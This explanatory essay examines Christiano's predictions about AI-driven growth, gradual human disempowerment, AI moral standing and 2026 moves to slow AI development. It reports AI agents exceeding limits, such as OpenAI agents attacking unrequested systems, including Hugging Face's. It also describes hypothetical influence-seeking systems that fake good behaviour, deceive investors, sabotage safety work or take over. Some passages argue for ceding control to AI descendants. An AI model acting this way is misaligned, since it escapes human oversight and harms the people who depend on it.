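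So far people seem to delegate tasks much more than goals. OpenAI's agents work more hours than its researchers, but the researchers still set the priorities, and most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. AI doesn't always stay within the limits its users intend, though. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that its models had sometimes pursued assigned tasks recklessly. The models were still pursuing goals that people had set, rather than separate goals of their own, but an owner can't safely leave a machine unsupervised without being able to rely on it to respect limits.

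### Getting what we can measure

People chose the automated PepsiCo's goal but came to find it worthless. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano explained how machines might acquire goals that nobody chose.

Developers train AI largely by trial and error, keeping whatever scores best. This works well for results they can measure quickly. A system can try many messages on Bob and learn which ones make him vote for Alice. It is much harder to train a system to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick test shows whether he decided well. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier than reducing actual crime.

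At first people can notice when a measure goes wrong and replace it. As the economy becomes more complicated, they need machines to do this too, and they train those machines on other measures. Investors might own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to improve the world, while their AI advisers only convince them that they are succeeding. Reported crime might fall because the police hide their failures and suppress complaints. In this scenario, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper", people might never all agree that something has gone wrong.

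Training might also produce systems that seek influence. Such a system would score well, because doing what developers reward is a good way to gain influence. Tests of good behaviour might only teach it to look well behaved. Christiano didn't know how often this would happen. Systems that seek influence might be common, because influence is useful for many different goals. But developers improve AI step by step, so they might get systems that do roughly the right thing before any are sophisticated enough to behave well just to gain influence.

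If influence-seeking systems became common, they could make themselves useful until people depended on them completely. A war or a serious cyberattack might then disrupt some of them, others might stop cooperating, and the failures could spread faster than people could respond. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang". He offered both stories as descriptions of what happens if nobody learns how to build AI that tries to do what people want.

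Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that Christiano was describing an ordinary principal-agent problem and greatly exaggerating it. Employers usually lose something because their agents' interests differ from their own, but the loss tends to grow in proportion to the value of the work. Suppose human agents produce 100 for us and we lose 10 because they don't do quite what we want. If machines produced 1,000 and we lost the same share, we would keep 900 instead of 90. We would be worse off only if we lost more than 91% of what the machines produced.

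Hanson knew of no research suggesting that smarter agents cause larger losses, other things being equal. Economists usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find modest losses. He doubted, for example, that a twelve-year-old king would do better with less capable advisers.

Child kings have sometimes lost power to their guardians. Edward V of England was twelve in 1483 when his uncle and protector, an experienced soldier and administrator, took the throne for himself and the boy disappeared. A rich child today is safer mainly because courts and police can stop a dishonest guardian. Economic models of agency usually take such enforcement for granted, but it might fail if machines ran the courts and the police too. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared advanced AI to 100 billion employees who together are much more powerful than humans. Once these employees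 did the world's work, people would have no other workforce, and the employees could stop them from taking the work back.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined Hanson's objection in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They concluded that economists had studied situations too different from these for the findings to transfer easily. This weakens Hanson's objection but doesn't show that the losses would be large.

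### When institutions no longer need people

Both of Christiano's 2019 stories begin with machines that fail to do what people want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if each machine did what its user asked, because economies, cultures and states serve people partly out of dependence on human work and thought. People also influence these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think the dependence may matter even more, though it is easy to overlook because we have never seen a society without it.

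| System | Why it has needed people | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers produce the goods and spend their wages on them | Production and most income no longer depend on workers |
| Culture | Ideas spread through people, so an idea that destroys its followers tends to die with them | AI can create ideas, pass them on and select among them |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate | Governments can tax AI profits and automate offices, police and armies |

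Political scientists have long argued that governments extended rights and education partly because they needed taxes, skilled workers and willing soldiers. "Rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Norway is an exception. It remained a democracy after it found oil in 1969, but it already had strong democratic institutions and still needed its people to work, pay taxes and defend the country. This evidence supports the idea that depending on citizens helps keep governments responsive, but it doesn't show what a government would do if it didn't need its citizens for anything.

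The evidence on culture is more limited. Kulveit and colleagues mention "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and unrelated models could later imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the character spread partly because AI models could reproduce it easily.

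Human values could lose influence over the future without anyone planning it. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose business to faster rivals, and states that keep people in charge of defence may fall behind states that don't. One system, such as the state, may also fail to correct another, such as the economy. If AI eliminates wages, a government can support people with a basic income, but they would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit calls it a shell game when critics answer a concern about one system by relying on another that is under similar pressure. When they hear that people may lose economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute income. When they hear that the state may stop responding to citizens, they answer that culture and democratic institutions will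 prevent it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment can become absolute. Suppose output grows by 20% a year for forty years, then stops growing because resources run short. Meanwhile, the share of output that serves people falls tenfold every twenty years.

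| Year | Total output | Share that serves people | What people receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 20 | 38 | 10% | 3.8 |
| 40 | 1,470 | 1% | 15 |
| 60 | 1,470 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 80 | 1,470 | 0.01% | 0.15 |

For forty years people become steadily richer and have little reason to complain. By the time they are poorer than when they began, they control almost nothing. The example assumes that their share keeps falling, which critics dispute. If it stopped at 1%, people would stay fifteen times as rich as they were at the start.

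Christiano expected little resistance because most people don't much care whether distant resources belong to agents who share their values. Growth of this kind would give them even less reason to resist. He later added that any state that slowed down alone would quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

### Would the owners lose control too?

Davidson was less convinced by Kulveit and colleagues. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he points out that when wages disappear, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If machines did earn wages, competition between copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would also keep shaping culture, because companies would make what those people wanted to buy.

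Most people might still lose their influence, since few own much capital. But Davidson doesn't see why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose theirs too. If their AI were trustworthy, it would warn them that they were about to lose everything through their rivalry, and a group that small could probably reach an agreement. He therefore expects that either a small group would end up with most of the power or disobedient AI would be the real cause of the trouble. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either of these outcomes.

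Rule by a small group would be a very different failure from the one Christiano described. Human values would still shape the future, but they would be those of a few people.

Ownership may protect people less than Davidson suggests. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the English aristocracy had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly failed to share in the new wealth. Kings likewise became figureheads. But the aristocrats generally stayed rich, so the comparison is much better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

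An owner can also keep the title to a fortune without really controlling it. Davidson notes that he could compete well by letting AI invest his money without oversight, but he would then be relying entirely on the AI's honesty, like the investors in Christiano's story. It also isn't obvious whom a government's AI should obey. If it obeyed the president personally, the country would move towards dictatorship, but if it obeyed the state as an institution, officials might end up approving decisions that no person had really made.

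Davidson questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. An AI that understood their interests and cared about them might give them more of what they want than they could get themselves, and refusing its help could be a grave mistake. Kulveit and colleagues would still count the loss of human influence as a danger, because people might be unable to correct the AI if it turned out to be wrong.

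He also doubts that AI could stay slightly unreliable for long. While people slowly lost power, millions of very capable AI systems could be working to make AI more trustworthy. If they were honest enough to make progress, the problem would shrink. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. Because disempowerment would be gradual, people could also study it as it happened and respond with better tools than they have now.

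Davidson tried to construct the best case for the opposing view and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones compete for customers, and AI with slightly wrong goals gives its users an advantage. These users become more successful and adopt beliefs that justify what they do, such as that an AI is entitled to pursue its own projects or that events twenty years away don't matter. They choose AI that doesn't contradict them and stop wanting the information that would save them. Those who object keep some control by investing, but they are a shrinking minority.

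Opinions differ widely on how likely such outcomes are. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, considers gradual disempowerment the default even if developers learn to align AI with its users, and thinks humans probably wouldn't survive it for long. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result. None of these judgements comes from a testable model, so the gap between Critch and Davidson mainly reflects how little anyone knows about the likelihood of these outcomes.

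*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. A society losing control of its courts, finances or power supply may struggle to build the next generation of chip factories. Serious disruption could stop disempowerment early, or turn a slow decline into a sudden crisis.

### Would other values be worse?

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear Of Future* (2023), Hanson argues that the future was never going to share our values, even without AI. Cultures have changed enormously over the past 100,000 years, at a rate that roughly follows technological and economic change. If that change becomes more than fifty times faster in the next century or so, as he expects, our descendants' values will soon differ greatly from ours. At fifty times the usual speed, two thousand years of cultural change would take forty years, so someone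 who grew up with today's values could grow old among people as foreign to them as the ancient Romans are to us.

If the human future would drift this far anyway, human control preserves much less of what we value than Christiano assumed. Hanson asks why it should matter so much whether our descendants come from "metal and math" or from parents. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that we should free artificial descendants to adapt to their new worlds and to choose what they become.

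Hanson's argument depends on how much culture can change human nature. The Romans loved their children, enjoyed jokes and feared death, as people do now. Biology seems to keep human values within a certain range, while a machine's goals depend on how people build and train it. Hanson thinks people assume this difference without being able to explain it. Machines trained on human writing may share many human concepts. But even if human values would drift as far as those of machines, that would be a reason to worry about both kinds of change.

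One reader objected that Hanson's post left out the most important difference, that all humans die in the AI scenario. Hanson accepts that people might hope to retire peacefully on their investments if change were gradual and many kinds of minds coexisted. He considers this far from assured if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would at today's pace.

Christiano looked forward to faster progress and a world where nobody has to work, but he would be sad if our descendants devoted themselves to some uninteresting goal that people gave them because it was easy to specify and useful at the time. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a similar future a "Disneyland with no children", a civilisation that keeps growing but contains nobody who can enjoy it.

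### Claims of moral standing

If machines can enjoy things or suffer, their interests may matter for their own sake. Christiano predicted in 2014 that machines would be able to argue persuasively for equal moral standing, and that an increasingly tolerant society would then hesitate to restrict their values, deny them rights or take back their resources.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett welcomes a future not shaped by human values alone. He thinks AI systems will probably be conscious and share human moral concepts, even if they don't share our goals. He would be happy to give them legal rights and some control over the future, just as he would human children whose values differ from his. Christiano warned that tolerance is itself a human preference, which machines wouldn't automatically share any more than bacteria or corporations do. People might therefore give up control to agents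 that felt no duty to be tolerant in return.

Companies that build AI have now joined the dispute over AI welfare. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, and the ban took effect in November. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that it covers only extreme cases and that Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. According to TechSpot (December 2026), he later called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare matters would become very hard to control.

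Christiano foresaw the subject of this dispute, but he expected machines to plead their own case, whereas here a company acted on its own uncertainty. The rule gives the models no property, votes or say in how anyone uses them, so it moves very little control away from people. Suleyman's objection is closer to Christiano's worry, because a machine that believes it has interests of its own might resist correction. But that would be a reason to train machines carefully, and it has no bearing on whether they can suffer.

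Competition could leave machines without protection even if most people believed they deserved it. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn warn that places that protect digital workers from mistreatment might lose business to places that don't.

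## Could societies prevent or delay these changes?

Competition of this kind would also penalise a country that held back automation. Christiano doubted that regulation would stop faster growth or falling wages. Stopping growth would take unprecedented cooperation and impose large losses on people alive today. Governments already struggle with environmental problems, which need less cooperation, cost less to fix and do clearer harm. Keeping people in jobs that machines could do would also be costly, and he thought it would be crazy to create unnecessary work. He considered the third change, a future not shaped by human values alone, the easiest to prevent, because people can control what machines aim for without giving up most of what they produce.

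Suppose full automation would raise growth from 2% to 20% a year.

| Policy | Output after 20 years (today = 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 38 | – |
| Supervision of machines that lowers growth to 19% | 32 | 15% |
| One-year delay | 33 | 15% |
| Two-year delay | 28 | 28% |
| Permanent ban | 1.5 | 96% |

If one country banned full automation on its own, its rivals' economies would be 26 times as large as its own after twenty years. Carefully supervising its machines instead would leave it 15% behind, so it could do that without waiting for other countries. The history of environmental treaties also suggests that cost matters. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and industry could replace those gases fairly cheaply. Replacing fossil fuels costs far more and has gone much more slowly.

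But supervising machines takes few resources only if people know how to control the machines' goals. If they don't, they need time to learn how, which they can gain only by slowing development. Christiano treated stopping growth and controlling machines as separate problems, but in 2026 many AI developers asked for a slowdown to keep control of the machines.

### Companies ask for more time

In June, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a way to pause development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The title refers to a situation in which everyone would be better off cooperating, but each has a reason not to. Suppose two companies each value racing alone at 4, slowing down together at 3, racing each other at 2 and slowing down alone at 1. Each does better by racing, whatever the other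 does, so both race and get 2 instead of the 3 they would get by slowing down together.

On 28 July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that they wanted the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The letter would not itself delay development, but it could make a later delay possible. OpenAI's endorsement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, likewise placed the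 need for a slowdown "at some point in the future".

By September, Amodei wanted to slow down AI development immediately. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree to limit the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states.

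Amodei hoped to gain a year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He also acknowledged that delay can do harm, as his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A delayed economy would still reach the same income levels eventually, but some people wouldn't live to see them. Losing control of AI could be permanent, so a delay looks more worthwhile to people who give great weight to the distant future.

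### What a waiting period would do

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how quickly AI could improve itself. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases.

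Waiting to use the newest AI model for research would delay progress by less than the length of the wait, because developers could keep using the previous model. The delay depends on how much faster research goes with the newest model than with the previous one.

| Waiting period | Delay if the new model makes research 25% faster | Delay if it makes research twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 days | 7 days |
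| 60 days | 12 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 18 days | 45 days |

The rule would therefore have little effect unless progress was fast. It would also limit the feedback in Christiano's story about automated research. With a 90-day wait, at most four generations of AI could each help build the next in a year, however fast they worked.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If rivals don't also wait, the delay may affect which company leads more than when anyone first reaches a given level of AI.

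On the same day, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control, and OpenAI's leaders suggested shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold. If they failed to do so, the limits could delay full automation much longer than a 90-day wait.

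None of these companies proposes to stop. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes safe AI is possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds this unsatisfactory. Anthropic tries to lead the industry so that others will copy its safety practices, but its lead also pushes rivals to develop AI faster, as Amodei admits. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think their influence makes up for the faster race.

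### Washington's response

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, responded to the September essay by arguing that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Anthropic's six-week delay shows he was partly right. But one company's restraint doesn't solve the prisoner's dilemma, and Amodei warned that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

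OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The one-page document calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and sets no limit on the pace of development. It may still make companies more careful. On the same day, Trump promised not to "stifle" AI and, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), supported building more data centres.

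Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. Complying with safety rules has fixed costs. If an audit costs $10 million, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million spends all of its revenue. Congress could reduce this burden by exempting smaller developers, but VandeHei and Allen point out that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and modify them.

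Critics of the industry also distrust the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the company winning the race should help set its speed. He also rejects the idea that any particular AI future is inevitable, since regulation changes what is profitable. His objection to the company's role is a reason to give governments the power to slow development, and Amodei's proposed law would give them some of that power. But eleven weeks after the first essay, the United States had no new law on the subject.

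### Votes against data centres

Local opposition has been more forceful. On 3 November, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres, and opponents of the industry won all but one (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones. In Ohio, four towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. A poll in October found that 71% of people in the state favoured a temporary ban on building more.

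Their reasons had little to do with Christiano's predictions. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists worries about water, electricity, land and noise. A company could satisfy many of these voters by building somewhere else or generating its own power, and neither would slow automation much.

Opponents have still disrupted a great deal of data center construction. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, local opposition blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the investment halted in the third quarter at $64 billion. That figure may not include projects that were only delayed,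 so it doesn't show whether opposition is weakening.

Legislators in 14 states also proposed statewide bans or pauses on data centre construction early in the year, and New York has since paused construction of very large data centres. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that some governments now introduce restrictions before anyone has proposed a project.

These numbers are large even compared with the nearly $1 trillion that the five biggest investors may spend on data centres in 2027. But the value of a blocked project may include several years of spending, and its owner may build elsewhere. If opposition made the world's stock of AI chips double every twelve months instead of every ten, it would take six years instead of five to reach Trammell and Korinek's 640 million virtual researchers. Under Greenblatt's formula, a fifth less computing power would slow software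 progress by about 10%. Local votes could therefore noticeably delay full automation if they spread to most places where companies can build, but votes in a few dozen towns wouldn't be enough.

### The economists' statement

Economists have mostly asked for preparation rather than delay. On 13 July, Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab published an open letter warning that institutions "must act now". More than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed too.

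The signatories said that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could bring large-scale job losses as well as major gains in living standards. They asked leaders to create incentives, guardrails and institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. The letter is four sentences long and proposes no particular law or tax. Someone who thinks explosive growth is unlikely could still sign it, because its predictions are only about what may happen.

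Economists including Anton Korinek, Joseph Stiglitz, Daron Acemoglu and Erik Brynjolfsson have argued for directing innovation towards tools that make workers more useful instead of machines that replace them. One reason is that replacing a worker can save a company money while society loses. Suppose an accountant earns $60,000 and software that does the same work costs $55,000. The company saves $5,000 by switching. If the accountant's next job produces and pays only $45,000, society has spent $55,000 to free a worker who adds $45,000 elsewhere, a loss of $10,000. A $6,000 tax on the software would prevent the switch.

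Trammell and Korinek doubt that such steering can work forever, because rising wages eventually make even an expensive robot worth building. Suppose a robot that can do all human work costs $200,000 a year and a worker costs $60,000. The table shows how long the worker stays cheaper.

| | No tax | 100% tax on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wages grow 2% a year, machine's cost constant | 61 years | 96 years |
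| Wages grow 3% a year, machine's cost constant | 41 years | 64 years |
| Wages grow 2% a year, machine's cost halves every two years | 3.3 years | 5.2 years |

Tools that help workers also raise their wages, which gives firms more reason to replace them, so steering can bring full automation closer. The tax delays the change by 35 years in the first case but by less than two in the last. Steering therefore helps most when machines improve slowly, which is when workers need it least. A government could protect jobs indefinitely by continuing to raise the tax, but the more output it gave up each year, the more its policy would resemble the ban that Christiano thought too costly to last.

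Steering technology could preserve both fast growth and the labour share in one narrow case. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can build more machines without people, but consumer goods still need human labour, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in making those goods is exactly one. If capital grows by 20% a year and has a weight of one third in making consumer goods, consumption and wages both grow by about 6.7% a year, and workers keep two thirds of the income from those goods. Workers would lose their share if the elasticity were higher, and consumption would stop growing fast if it were lower. No government could steer technology precisely enough to hold the elasticity at one.

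A delay could still be useful because it would give workers time to acquire capital and governments time to prepare for redistribution. Governments could also reserve some work for people. Korinek expects people to keep some jobs, including overseeing AI as the final judge of human values. That work would provide some employment and help preserve human control.

### Was Christiano wrong about regulation?

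Christiano predicted weak regulation, which is compatible with people objecting. So far, no American measure would stop a company from replacing a worker with a cheaper machine. The companies' proposals would slow AI development by weeks or perhaps a couple of years, and most voters who rejected data centres were protecting their own towns. The events of 2026 are therefore mainly evidence about the timing of changes in growth and wages.

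They fit his view of the third change surprisingly well. He thought people were most likely to coordinate over machines' goals, and that researchers might do some of the coordinating themselves. Most of the year's proposals concern human control, and AI researchers signed many of them. But he also expected most people to do little about it, and he didn't foresee that AI companies would ask for limits on their own work before many people had lost their jobs to AI.

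Opposition could grow if many people lose their jobs, or shrink if AI makes most voters richer, because a slowdown would then cost them more. Lotz reports that calls for restrictions are building as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift, so Congress may pass a law in 2027. A 90-day waiting period would be very weak evidence against Christiano's prediction, but a binding limit on what machines may do would be strong evidence against it if governments kept enforcing the limit after a rival country without one had begun to grow much faster.
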